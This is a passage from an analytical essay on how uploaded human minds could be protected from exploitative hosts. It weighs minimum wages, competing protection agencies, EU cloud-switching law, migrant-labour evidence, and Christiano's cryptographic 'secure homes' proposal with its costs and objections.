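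This evidence supports caution about new agencies, but it doesn't show that the law is useless. Even if an investigation comes too late to help the child concerned, the threat of one may deter other parents, and a study of investigated families would miss that effect. Without good criteria for judging ethics boards, we can't tell whether they work. Enforcers also don't have to be better people than hosts if they have different interests. A judge on a fixed salary earns nothing from Ruth's unpaid work, whereas her host earns 60 a day from it. The judge might still be lazy or ignorant, and the difference in interests helps only while the host can't bribe the judge.

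Republican political philosophers, who define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary will, answer the question of who controls the enforcers by letting citizens challenge them. Frank Lovett, in a passage Chomanski quotes, describes citizens as having an effective opportunity to contest their representatives' decisions, so that officials must answer to the public for how they use their discretion. In Ruth's case, if an inspector wrongly cleared her host, someone could challenge the decision and have another body review it.

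Chomanski doubts that voters would check how well a government protects uploaded people, because doing so would be difficult and time-consuming, and most voters know little about even basic matters of policy. This would be a serious problem if contesting a decision required a majority, but a single relative, journalist or charity can bring an appeal without most voters hearing of it. Relatives would be especially useful, since their motive does not depend on public opinion and they would notice if Ruth stopped answering their messages. But if a person has been copied ten thousand times, their relatives may not know that a particular copy exists, and so could not help it.

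If uploaded people could vote, they could contest decisions themselves, but a host could also manufacture voters. A host could reverse an election decided by 5,000 votes by making 5,001 extra copies of one contented employee who supported the losing side. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Any limit strict enough to stop hosts from manufacturing voters would also reduce the influence of uploaded people who disagreed with their hosts.

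### A minimum wage

Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wage laws among the regulations a state might want to enforce inside computers. Hanson has objected that a minimum wage for emulations could promote slavery. If wages are close to the cost of hardware, as he forecasts, enslaving workers would bring little profit, and a minimum wage could increase that profit by raising what free workers are paid.

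Suppose running an uploaded lawyer costs 40 a day, competition has cut pay to 41, and guarding a slave costs 5. A slave owner saves 1 in wages and spends 5 on guards, so slavery loses 4 a day. Now the state sets a minimum wage of 60, and the price of legal work rises to match. An owner who secretly pays only the running costs saves 20 in wages and spends 5 on guards, making 15 a day per slave. If inspectors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the owner on any day, the fine must exceed 15,000 per slave to make slavery unprofitable.

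A minimum wage does have this effect in the example, but so would anything else that raised free workers' pay, such as limits on copying, a union of copies or a sudden shortage of lawyers. Few people would want to keep free workers poor to reduce the temptation to enslave them. The objection does show that a state should not raise wages unless it can also find and punish illegal hosts, because a minimum wage that only honest employers obeyed would move work to dishonest ones.

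A minimum wage would also put some people out of work. An uploaded person whose work is worth 50 a day can cover running costs of 40, but nobody will hire them if the minimum wage is 60. A biological worker in that position may be able to claim unemployment benefits. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a universal safety net for digital minds would need limits on reproduction in the short run, because a state that promised everyone 40 a day could otherwise owe it to a million new copies by the next day.

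The law would also have to specify whether the minimum wage applied to calendar time or subjective time. If it applied to each calendar day, employers would have to pay a person running at a tenth of normal speed 60 for a tenth of a day's work, and would hire only fast workers. A minimum for each subjective hour would avoid this, but inspectors would need to know how fast each person had run. The host keeps those records, so it could run a worker for eighty subjective hours and pay for only eight.

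## The view that a choice of hosts is the remedy

Chomanski argues that an uploaded person is in danger whenever a single institution is in charge of protecting them and they cannot leave it. He therefore proposes competition, both between private firms and between states. He also doubts that regulators would try hard enough. An inspector on a fixed salary, for example, earns nothing extra by finding a false entry in a host's records. Chomanski wants people to be able to profit from finding mistreatment.

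### Protection agencies and a choice of citizenship

Chomanski assumes that uploaded people could do valuable work and earn an income. He expects them to spend some of that income on protection, which would create a market for agencies that sell it. The agencies would compete on price and quality, and a dissatisfied client could switch to another. Each agency could win clients whom its rivals protected badly, so it would have a reason to watch for mistreatment even if nobody there acted out of kindness.

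He also suggests letting uploaded people choose their citizenship at will. States would then offer them good conditions in return for tax, which he sums up as "no protection without taxation". He describes both ideas as schematic and leaves open whether an agency would own any computers. An agency that owned them would itself be a host, while one that didn't would have to influence whoever held the hardware.

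A host could try to keep its uploaded people secret. Chomanski replies that secrecy would hamper any other system too, and that such a large project would be hard to hide. He adds that agencies would invent ways to find secret laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. Schons estimates that one uploaded person needs 20,000 GPUs. If each draws 700 watts, together they use 14 megawatts, which is more than the consumption of 10,000 American homes. But this is less than 3 per cent of the power of a 500-megawatt data centre, and an electricity meter cannot show whether the processors are running a person or training a chatbot.

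Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves identity, people could hire an agency before the scan. Ruth, the engineer with a terminal illness, could do so while she still had a bank account and could refuse the scan. She could make the host promise to release her data on request and to admit the agency's staff. Hosts would also compete hardest for her then, because none of them could run her yet. A host might offer a generous first year and plan to cut her pay afterwards, so she should care more about the terms for leaving than about the opening offer.

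Chomanski concedes that competition would probably not help emulated animals, which cannot explain their choices or sign contracts. It also would not help a person whose emulation came out badly damaged, a copy no agency had heard of, or anyone in a state that treated uploaded people as property.

### What a move requires

Changing agency might take only a signature, but changing host means moving a mind from one data centre to another. The person needs a way to ask for the move, a complete and current snapshot, compatible emulator software and a licence to use it, a host willing to take them, and money for the transfer. They also need to know that the old host has deleted its copy.

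The host carries the person's messages, so it can suppress a request to leave. A contract made before the scan could instead require the host to release the data every five years unless the person told the agency that they wanted to stay. The agency would still have to know that the message came from the person.

An incomplete snapshot may lack memories, and an old one leaves out everything that has happened since the host saved it. At ten gigabits a second, sending a snapshot would take 19 hours at the low end of Schons's range (86 terabytes) and 80 days at the high end (8.6 petabytes). The host could send most of the data while the person carried on as usual, then pause them and send whatever had changed. If 1 per cent of the larger snapshot had changed, the pause would last 19 hours.

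The new host's software also has to run the snapshot without changing the person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that people could generally move between operators whose brain models were comparable. But if a model depended closely on specialised chips, moving could be difficult, a problem they call "operator lock-in".

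A cheaper host might simulate a person less accurately. An emulator advances the brain in short steps of simulated time, and halving the step typically doubles the computing. A host that used steps twice as long might therefore charge 20 a day instead of 40. But Linssen and Koene point out that steps that are too long make neurons fire together artificially. Hosts might also store numbers less precisely. Modern computers use 64 bits for a number by default, while some brain models use 8, which allow only 256 different values, so a person who moved to a cheaper host could end up with a worse memory.

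Linssen and Koene propose comparing an emulation with the original person using established tests of memory, planning, language and motor skill, and questions about private memories. Running the same tests before and after a move to a new host would reveal serious damage. They think even a comprehensive set of tests would not be enough to prove fidelity, so a subtle change might go unnoticed.

A compatible host still needs permission to run the emulator software. If the old host owns the only good emulator, it could obey a court order to release the person's data but refuse to license the program that reads the data. If the host has adjusted its software to fit one brain, part of what makes that person distinctive may also be in code that the host claims to own. An open-source emulator would remove the need for a licence and let an agency check the program for hidden controls. But it would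 also make theft more useful, because anyone with a stolen snapshot could run it.

An uploaded person whose work is valuable should easily find a new host willing to take them, but someone with a faulty emulation might have more trouble. Linssen and Koene want clear liability for defects that date from the upload and for damage from years of running at low fidelity. A new host might turn away someone whose damage it could later have to pay for.

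### The copy left behind

When an uploaded person changes hosts, the old host sends the new one a copy of their data. Unlike a tenant, who leaves an empty flat, the person leaves the original data behind until the old host deletes it. A host that keeps the data can run it and put that version of the person, who would remember asking to leave, back to work.

If the old host keeps a copy of the person that is willing to work, the person's threat to leave is weaker. The copy can also make a second host's offer unprofitable. Suppose the person's work sells for 100 a day and the second host spends 55 a day on running costs, so it can pay the person up to 45. If there is demand for only one such worker, the old host, whose costs are 40, can sell the copy's work for 54. The second host would then lose money even if it paid the person nothing, so the person would lose their new job to the copy.

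The more often an uploaded person changes hosts, the more likely it is that a former host has kept a copy of them. If each host has a 5 per cent chance of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one former host has one after five moves is 23 per cent.

An honest host may also fail to delete everything. Linssen and Koene expect operators to sell different levels of backup in case of a disaster at a data centre. Suppose a host saves a snapshot every day, keeps it for 90 days and stores it in three places, giving it 270 files to delete. If each deletion has a 99.9 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, there is a 24 per cent chance that at least one file survives. Better backups protect the person against accidents but make it harder to delete every copy when the person leaves.

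Nobody can search every disk a dishonest host might own. The host could wipe a drive in front of witnesses, but that would prove only that one copy was gone. The person also has a reason to delay deletion, because they need the old copy as a fallback until tests show that the new one works. The longer the host keeps the fallback, the more time it has to duplicate it.

Deleting the retained copy harms nobody only if it has not run since the move. If the host has run it for ten years, it has become a second person, with ten years of memories that the one who left does not share. A court that enforced the original promise to delete would kill the second person, who had also wanted to leave. Ordering the copy's release would be better, though two people would then have a claim to the same savings.

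An uploaded person who wants to stop running for good also needs their copies deleted. Linssen and Koene suggest that a suffering person could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, though operators and regulators may differ on whether to allow it. A person with a choice of hosts might find one that agrees, but an earlier host with a copy could still restart them.

### Evidence from migrant workers

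Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates depend on an employer to sponsor their visa. Until a 2011 reform removed the requirement, workers whose contracts had ended generally needed that employer's permission to take another job in the country, and otherwise had to leave. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) compares workers whose contracts ended before and after the reform to measure monopsony power, which is an employer's power to hold down pay because its workers have few other jobs they can take.

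The reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country. More of them changed employers, but firms also kept more of their workers because fewer left the country. These results fit the theory of outside options.

Firms wanted fewer new arrivals and paid them less, presumably because a worker who could later leave was worth less to the firm that brought them in. Uploading could follow the same pattern. Suppose a host pays 100,000 to scan somebody who cannot afford it, and expects to make 30 a day from their work, so that it needs about nine years to recover the cost. If the person can leave after one year, the host has recovered only 10,950, so it would ask for money in advance or scan fewer poor people. A right to leave would then help people who had already uploaded, partly at the expense of those still waiting.

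The number of employers also affects pay. *Monopsony power and guest worker programs* estimates from American visa data that workers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled jobs, earn about 10 per cent less in a market with two employers than in one with a very large number, and 13 per cent less in a market with only one. Adding a second employer therefore reduces the loss by only 3 percentage points. Markets with few employers may differ in other ways that affect wages, but the figures are evidence that two hosts would fall well short of a competitive market.

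The workers in both studies took their skills with them when they left, so a firm in Dubai could not keep using the skills of a builder who had quit. The evidence therefore applies to an uploaded person only if the old host deletes its copy.

### The EU's rules on changing cloud provider

Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has required cloud computing companies and other providers of data processing services to let customers switch providers. They must remove commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. Customers can move their data to another provider of the same type of service or to their own machines. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* gives two months as the longest notice a provider can demand.

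The provider then has 30 days to complete the transfer, or longer if technically necessary. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to collect any remaining data, according to Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime*. All these periods run in calendar time. The three months of notice and transfer would feel like about 25 years to someone running at 100 times normal speed, or 18 hours at the speed of the Fudan simulation.

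Under the EU Data Act, providers may charge for the direct costs of a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They may still impose a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* notes that the Act gives no other indication of what is proportionate. If an uploaded person had a year left on a contract at 40 a day, and a court allowed a penalty equal to the whole remaining fee, leaving would cost 14,600. Someone who could save 30 a day would need 16 months to save that much.

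In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the Data Act's rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes an exemption for custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025. Rented infrastructure would not be exempt, and the rules on switching charges would still apply. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* covers a later draft by the Council, which represents the member states. That draft would exempt older contracts if the provider had adapted most of the service's features to the customer, as well as older contracts with many smaller providers. It would also write the right to charge early termination penalties into the main text of the Act.

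The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments were not yet law, because talks with the European Parliament were still to come (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 22 October 2026). The exemptions would not affect uploaded people directly, because nobody signed a contract to host one before September 2025. But a future law that permanently exempted custom-made services would benefit a host that fits its service to a single brain.

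The rules would help an uploaded person obtain a snapshot, because the data a provider must release are, according to Taylor Wessing, essentially the customer's content. They probably would not require the old host to hand over its emulator. They aim for "functional equivalence", which RPC explains as similar performance and functionality after a switch, though not necessarily identical features. That standard is reasonable for a payroll system, but an uploaded person might not be satisfied with a memory that was only similar after a move.

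Lawyers also disagree about how easily a customer can end a contract. Taylor Wessing describes a right to terminate at any time on two months' notice. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only have the data moved. If customers can only have the data moved, an uploaded person might have to pay both hosts until the old contract ran out.

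A larger gap is that the right to switch belongs to the customer. An uploaded person could use it if they or their trustee had signed the hosting contract. But if an employer rented the machines, the employer would be the customer and the person would be part of its data. The Act would then make it easier for the employer to move the person to a cheaper or less scrupulous host.

The Act also requires contracts to guarantee that the old provider will erase the customer's data after the collection period. This would give the person a claim if a copy turned up, but no way to find out whether one existed. The old host would lawfully hold the data for at least 30 days after the transfer, during which a copy running at 100 times normal speed could live for eight years.

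### Whether competition would reach the person

Chomanski's agencies need paying clients, but a host that mistreats someone can also withhold the pay they would need to hire one. Even under an honest host, low wages would make protection hard to afford. If copying cut pay to 41 a day and running costs were 40, a person would have 1 left for protection and everything else. Ten thousand copies could pool 10,000 a day and hire good lawyers, but someone whose skills were out of date might have nothing to contribute.

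An agency could take its fee from the wages it recovered, as some lawyers do. It would still have to learn that the client existed and find a way to talk to them. An uploaded person who had hired the agency before the scan would have a large advantage here over a copy made in secret.

Hosts could also agree not to take one another's residents. In the earlier example, a rival's offer of 45 raised the person's pay by 15 a day, so a host with 5,000 such people could save 75,000 a day if its rivals stopped making offers. Companies have made similar agreements. In 2010, Apple, Google and four other technology firms settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused them of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees.

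Mergers would reduce the choice of hosts even without a secret agreement, and Linssen and Koene warn that monopolies could arise among operators. Chomanski notes that people are less vulnerable if their possible suppliers are antagonistic, so that one becomes more likely to help as another becomes less likely to. An uploaded person might therefore be better protected by having two antagonistic hosts to choose from than five with the same owner.

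Protection agencies might also merge. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that agencies competing in one territory would tend to give way to a single dominant one, because clients want the agency that is strongest in a dispute with the others. Uploaded people would then depend on one protector again, which is the situation Chomanski wants to avoid.

States might compete for hosts instead of residents. A host that makes 30 a day from each of 5,000 people earns 150,000 a day, and a 10 per cent tax would bring in 15,000. One uploaded person who earned 30 a day and paid the same rate would bring in 3. A state could therefore gain more by promising the host weak rules on copying and leaving. Shipowners already register ships in countries with low taxes and lax labour laws, and the crew have no say in the choice.

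A free choice of citizenship would not solve this by itself. A state can protest about the treatment of its citizens abroad, but its police cannot enter a data centre in another country. The person would be safer with their data on that state's territory, but the old host would have to release them first. States that had to pay for policing and courts might also be reluctant to accept someone who earned only 1 a day above running costs.

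An agency without access to the hardware can sue the host, pay it to behave better, or organise clients against it. A lawsuit needs evidence and a court with authority over the host. Payment works only if the agency can tell whether the host has behaved as agreed. A threat to withdraw clients could be stronger. If the agency represented 1,000 of a host's residents and each brought in 30 a day, their departure would cost the host 30,000 a day. But the host would ignore the threat if it could refuse to release the residents or replace them with copies it had kept.

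The host might also bribe the agency to keep quiet. By paying a client 5 a day instead of 30, the host saves 25, and it could offer the agency 10 of that, while the client pays the agency a daily fee of 1. An agency with 10,000 such clients would lose 3.65 million a year in fees if they all left after a scandal. If it expected to lose a full year's fees, it should refuse the bribe unless the chance of discovery on any given day was below about 1 in 365,000. The chance might be that low if nobody else could see inside the machines.

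The agency would have more power if it held a recent snapshot of each client, but its clients would then need protection from the agency too.

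## The view that cryptography and distributed hosting can protect the person

An agency that stored only encrypted snapshots could return a client's data after an accident without being able to read the data or start a copy. Ordinary encryption does not protect a person who is running, because a processor normally works on decrypted data, and whoever owns the processor can copy or alter that data. Some cryptographic methods would let a host run a person without being able to read their data. Others would divide the data, or the power to run the person, among several parties.

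These methods need the host's agreement or a law that requires them. A person can most easily insist on them before the scan, while still able to refuse it. None of them helps someone whose host already has an unprotected copy.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think open-source emulator software would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they cannot. They write about the danger to society, but the same condition applies to an uploaded person, since someone who steals a snapshot also needs an emulator to run it.

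### A home that the host cannot open

The most detailed proposal is *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He worries that somebody could obtain a digital person's code and run many copies in horrible conditions. He describes how to change the code so that the person keeps some control even if an adversary has all of the code.

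The first part of the proposal gives the person a virtual home. They decide what it looks like, whether to hear a message and what form a visitor takes. They can visit virtual worlds on other people's servers, limit what they experience there, and return home quickly. They can also pause themselves for as long as they like, or permanently. The home has private storage and computers, so the person can check signatures, hold encrypted conversations and keep secret keys, including keys to money. Christiano estimates that the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second without adding much to the cost of running the person.

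Programmers first write the home, then combine it with the person into one program. They obfuscate this program, scrambling it so that it still works but nobody can read it or usefully change it. Finally, the person distributes the scrambled program and, Christiano writes, "hopefully" destroys any unprotected copies.

That last step brings back the problem of the retained copy, because the technicians who scan a brain have the raw data before anyone can scramble it. Several parties could share the work of scrambling. For the Ethereum blockchain, *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes a process of this kind that stays secure if at least one party is honest. But somebody would still have to operate the scanner, and the person would be safer if that were not the future host.

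Standard obfuscation applies to a circuit, a fixed calculation that takes an input, produces an output and stops. A person keeps changing, so Christiano obfuscates a "controller" that advances them one step at a time according to a rule C:

(next state, output) = C(present state, input).

The host stores the person's state in an encrypted file, with a digital signature that only the controller can produce. For each step, the host gives the controller this file and the next input. The controller checks the signature, decrypts the state and applies the rule. It then encrypts and signs the new state and returns it with the person's output. The obfuscation hides the secret keys for these operations inside the controller. If the host alters the stored file, the signature no longer matches and the controller will not run it.

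The host therefore cannot edit the person, read their memories or write directly to their senses. A person who can pause at home is also safe from the threat of unpleasant surroundings, which cut the share from 30 to 5 in an earlier example. They can pause between offers too, so the host gains nothing by speeding them up.

Christiano acknowledges that the host can still stop the person, run several copies from the same state, or restore an older one. The host could show a billion different messages to the same snapshot until one got the response it wanted. It might also find a message that exploits a bug in the home, or persuade the person to hand over their own code. He suggests that people might choose not to be able to inspect their code, but thinks enough persuasion could probably still get them into trouble.

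### What obfuscation guarantees

The cryptographer Boaz Barak and colleagues began the formal study of obfuscation in 2001. In its strongest form, someone who has the scrambled program can learn nothing more from it than they could by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. According to *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025), Barak and his colleagues proved that this form is impossible in general. They proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation.

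Take two programs of the same size that always give the same output for the same input. One might calculate (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. Somebody scrambles one of them. The scrambling meets the standard if nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guess which program it was. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) writes this condition as

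|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here C₀ and C₁ are the two programs, iO is the scrambling, and D is any efficient test for telling them apart. The security parameter λ sets the strength of the scheme, and negl(λ) is a quantity that becomes negligible as λ grows.

An obfuscator of this kind may still help somebody hide a key, although the definition does not mention secrets. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum proved that an efficient one is the best possible obfuscator, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) includes in its history of the field. Roughly, if any scrambled version of the controller of a given size hides its key, this method will hide the key too, provided the programmers first pad the controller to that size. The method cannot hide anything that the person's own words reveal.

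For years many cryptographers doubted that indistinguishability obfuscation was possible. An audience member said so to Aayush Jain when he presented his group's approach in Japan in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020). In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to construct it from four assumptions that cryptographers already had good reason to believe. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the theory but called the method "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days.

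### The cost of sealing a mind

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation slows a computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. At ten billion, one second of thought would take about 317 years on the same hardware. He doubts that research will ever reduce the slowdown enough to make obfuscating the whole person and home practical, so he looks for ways to obfuscate only the controller.

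One way is to run most of the computation under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The controller would check and decrypt the results. Christiano guesses that the slowdown would eventually settle at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The host could also do the calculation and attach a proof that it did so correctly, which the controller checks. Christiano thinks the overhead of such proofs could come closer to 2 times than 100. A proof does not keep the calculation private, so the person's state would need separate protection. The host may know that it is simulating a brain as long as it cannot learn that brain's state, and Christiano thinks a method designed for this one task might add only another factor of 2. He would not be surprised if the whole scheme eventually slowed a person down by a factor of 2, but he also finds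 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. These are guesses about methods that nobody has yet developed.

These differences in overhead matter a great deal to someone whose work has to cover their running costs. If the work is worth 100 a day and unprotected running costs are 40, a factor of 2 raises the cost to 80. That leaves 20 to divide, of which the person gets 10. At a factor of 2.5, the work only just pays for the computing. At 10 the cost is 400 a day, and at 10,000 it is 400,000.

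A share of 10 is better for the person than the 1 they would get if the host had a willing copy. But the host's profit also falls to 10, so it would rather host an unprotected person and would need a strong reason to accept a protected one. Somebody with savings could afford a more expensive method by running slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, computing with a tenfold overhead would cost 0.40 a day. Interest of 5 per cent on savings of 2,920 would cover that indefinitely, though storage would be extra. Christiano himself expects the cost to stay too high for most digital people.

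Engineers can now run medium-sized language models under homomorphic encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processing a private text of 128 tokens, or word fragments, with Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Using eight GPUs was faster but took more than twice as much computing, about 202 GPU-seconds. The system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds for the same number of tokens on one H100.

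The same job without encryption takes about 2 trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. The fastest encrypted run on a single GPU is therefore roughly 10,000 times slower. This figure equals the worst of the three slowdowns that Christiano considered plausible for his whole scheme, and it does not include the obfuscated controller. If running a person without encryption takes 20,000 GPUs, as Schons estimates, running that person at normal speed with the same slowdown would take 200 million.

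A brain would probably be harder to encrypt than a language model of the same size. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the server can read the model's parameters, and only the user's text is secret. The closest equivalent in a brain is the strength of each synapse, which is part of what the host must not see. The computer would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers throughout, which takes more computation than multiplying them by plain ones. An ordinary emulator can also save time by skipping inactive neurons, but a host that can't read the brain's state doesn't know which ones are inactive.

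This type of homomorphic encryption also limits accuracy. It can only add and multiply, so Fan and colleagues replace other functions with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range of inputs, which they estimate from sample texts. Polynomials poorly imitate a neuron that fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, because its behaviour changes abruptly at that point. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server may try to learn from the data but will follow the agreed procedure, and they do not try to prevent it from cheating or refusing service. A host in a dispute might do both, so an uploaded person would also need the proofs of correct calculation.

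Obfuscation is much further behind. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* gives some idea of how much early methods enlarged a program. In one group of methods, the scrambled program's size grew with the 10.92th power of the original's, so doubling the original made the result about 1,900 times bigger. Researchers reduced this to the fifth power, so doubling the original made the result 32 times bigger. With some later methods, the scrambled program's size grows almost in proportion to the combined size of the original and a proof about it.

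*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method speeds up one step of obfuscation by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸. Another step still requires a lot of computation, and the June 2026 revision still describes obfuscation as "far from practical". The security proof also relies on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the software at that point hid only a key, not a whole program, and that its settings might have provided less security than estimated.

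Suegami's list of remaining tasks ended with decrypting homomorphic results and checking proofs inside an obfuscated program, both of which the controller that needs less computation has to do. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 plan of the Ethereum Foundation team behind this work, puts the roadmap at 10 per cent complete and sets a target of obfuscating a program that takes 64 bits of input, enough for eight letters of ordinary text.

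### One timeline

The second part of the proposal is meant to prevent rewinding and unauthorised copying. It needs a small piece of trusted hardware, a tamper-resistant device that follows fixed rules even if its owner tries to interfere. In Christiano's scheme, the device holds a secret signing key and a counter. When somebody wants to send the person an input, the device signs the input together with the counter's current value, then adds one to the counter. The controller accepts an input only if it has a valid signature with the number the person expects next.

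Suppose a host offers the person a bad contract, the device signs the offer with the number 500, and the person refuses. The host restores the snapshot from just before the offer and writes a more tempting version. The device can only sign the new version as 501, but the restored person expects 500, so the controller rejects it. The host can replay the original offer with its original signature, but the person will refuse again because the same program with the same inputs gives the same result.

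This would prevent a host from trying 1,000 versions of an offer and keeping the one in which the person signs. The host also could not run test copies on different tasks or start a willing copy during a dispute, so the person's share would return from 1 to 30. The person can still agree to a second copy by supplying the public key of another device, which the new copy will use from then on. Ideally the manufacturer signs the keys of all its devices, so that the person can tell a real device from an imitation.

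The host can replay old inputs as often as it likes, and each replay would presumably feel to the person as it did the first time. If the home works, though, the host could replay only experiences that the person allowed. Snapshots from before the protection began are a more serious danger, because the host could start each one with its own new device.

Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices. Each one holds two secrets and will reveal either, but never both. Before each step, the host gives the person the next input and the serial numbers of 100 unused devices. The home runs both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of zeros and ones. The string determines which secret the host must reveal from each of the current 100 devices. A different input should produce a different string, so the host would need both secrets from at least one device to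 try a second input.

A hundred devices would be too few if the host could calculate the hash function itself, because it could find two messages with the same string in about 10 to the power 15 tries, which is feasible for a data centre. With 256 devices the search would be infeasible, but someone who received one message a minute would use up about 370,000 devices a day. Collecting the messages and delivering them together once a day would reduce that to 256.

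A third version replaces the trusted device with a small quantum computer that holds a secret nobody can copy. Christiano gives the general idea at least 85 per cent odds of working but says it needs new analysis. This version would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the entire home.

### Objections from the discussion

In the LessWrong discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, one commenter pointed out that the scheme does not stop a host from deleting the person or pausing them forever. If the person refuses to run on the host's terms, the host has no reason to keep them. The scheme is therefore useful only against people who would exploit someone but would not painlessly switch them off, and the commenter wondered how many such people there are.

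Another participant replied that an adversary would then not even try to run the person, which is better than being coerced. The first commenter agreed and gave the example of a company that offers cheap hosting but profits by forcing its residents to do menial work. If it could not force them, it would have no reason to take them in. This argument is convincing for hosts that want labour. But a host that has lost interest in a person because their skills are out of date would not exploit them anyway, and it can still delete them to save on storage.

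Backups would normally protect against deletion, but the rule against rewinding also stops old backups from accepting new inputs. The same commenter explained that a rescuer would first have to feed the backup every signed input the lost person had received since it was made, in the same order. If the last backup is a year old, recomputing that year would cost 14,600 at 40 a day without encryption. A hostile host would probably not have handed over the inputs.

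The commenter suggested an exception in which trusted parties could certify that the original was gone and let the backup start afresh. The person would lose everything since the backup. The exception would also weaken the scheme, because a host that bribed or deceived those parties could restore the person to an earlier state. Backing up frequently and sending a record of inputs elsewhere each day would reduce the loss to a day, but would need the host's continuing cooperation.

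Someone who refuses all input is alone. Commenters compared this to solitary confinement and asked whether it was one of the horrible conditions the scheme was meant to prevent. One reply was that two people in separate homes could hold a call that felt like sitting in the same room, and could use their secret keys to check that neither was being impersonated. But the calls go through the host's network, so the host can cut them off. Another suggestion was to invite friends into the home, but if encryption slowed each home down by a factor of 10, a protected home inside another would run 100 times slower. The person can always pause instead, which ends the loneliness but lets the host decide whether they ever wake.

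Another commenter worried that a host could use what goes in and out of the home to train an AI model to predict the person's replies, then test offers on the model as often as it liked. A model already trained on many other people might need little data about this one. It would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, with none of the person's hidden memories, but it could be enough to find the lowest wage the person would accept. The commenter suggested rewording everything the person says to remove personal patterns, or talking only to people who keep no records, though either would make friendship with outsiders harder.

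The discussion also produced an idea for limiting copies without special hardware. The person would regularly post a fingerprint of their state to a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain, and refuse to continue until others had added enough new entries. If they saw too many posts under their own name, they would stop. They could also use the dates on the entries to work out how fast the host was running them. A host could show them a false record, but in some systems producing one takes a lot of computing. The method limits only copies with different histories, because identical copies would post identical fingerprints.

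One participant asked why uploaded people would not keep physical control of their own machines, as biological people do of their bodies. Another replied, "That's plan A." This second participant expected most people to live in densely packed computing centres to be near their friends, and to rely mainly on trust.

### Trusted hardware in the host's possession

Trusted hardware could also protect the person without obfuscation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that encrypt a program's memory and are meant to keep it secret from the machine's owner. These processors support remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A relative or a protection agency could check this statement before releasing the key to the person's data. The processors work at close to normal speed, so this is the only protection in this section that might be affordable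 with present technology.

Published attacks suggest that hardware protection would not hold against a determined host. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys, including those used for attestation, from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000. A few weeks earlier, a group at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had defeated similar protections on slightly older servers with a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

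For a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, this may be an acceptable risk, since the provider has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer's data. An uploaded person's host has constant physical access and a direct financial motive. If the sums in the earlier examples are dollars, a willing copy raises the host's income from $30 to $59 a day, and the extra $29 would pay for $1,000 of equipment in 35 days. With a stolen attestation key, the host could also convince the person's relatives, through false statements, that the person was on protected hardware when they were running on an ordinary machine.

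Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* also notes that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware. It recommends open designs from several manufacturers, with inspection and shielding. It also calls for methods that use a little secure hardware to protect a lot of computing, and the counter is one such method. Because the counter only signs short messages, it doesn't have to be in the host's building. Christiano says a trusted third party could do the same job if the person accepted a round trip for every new input.

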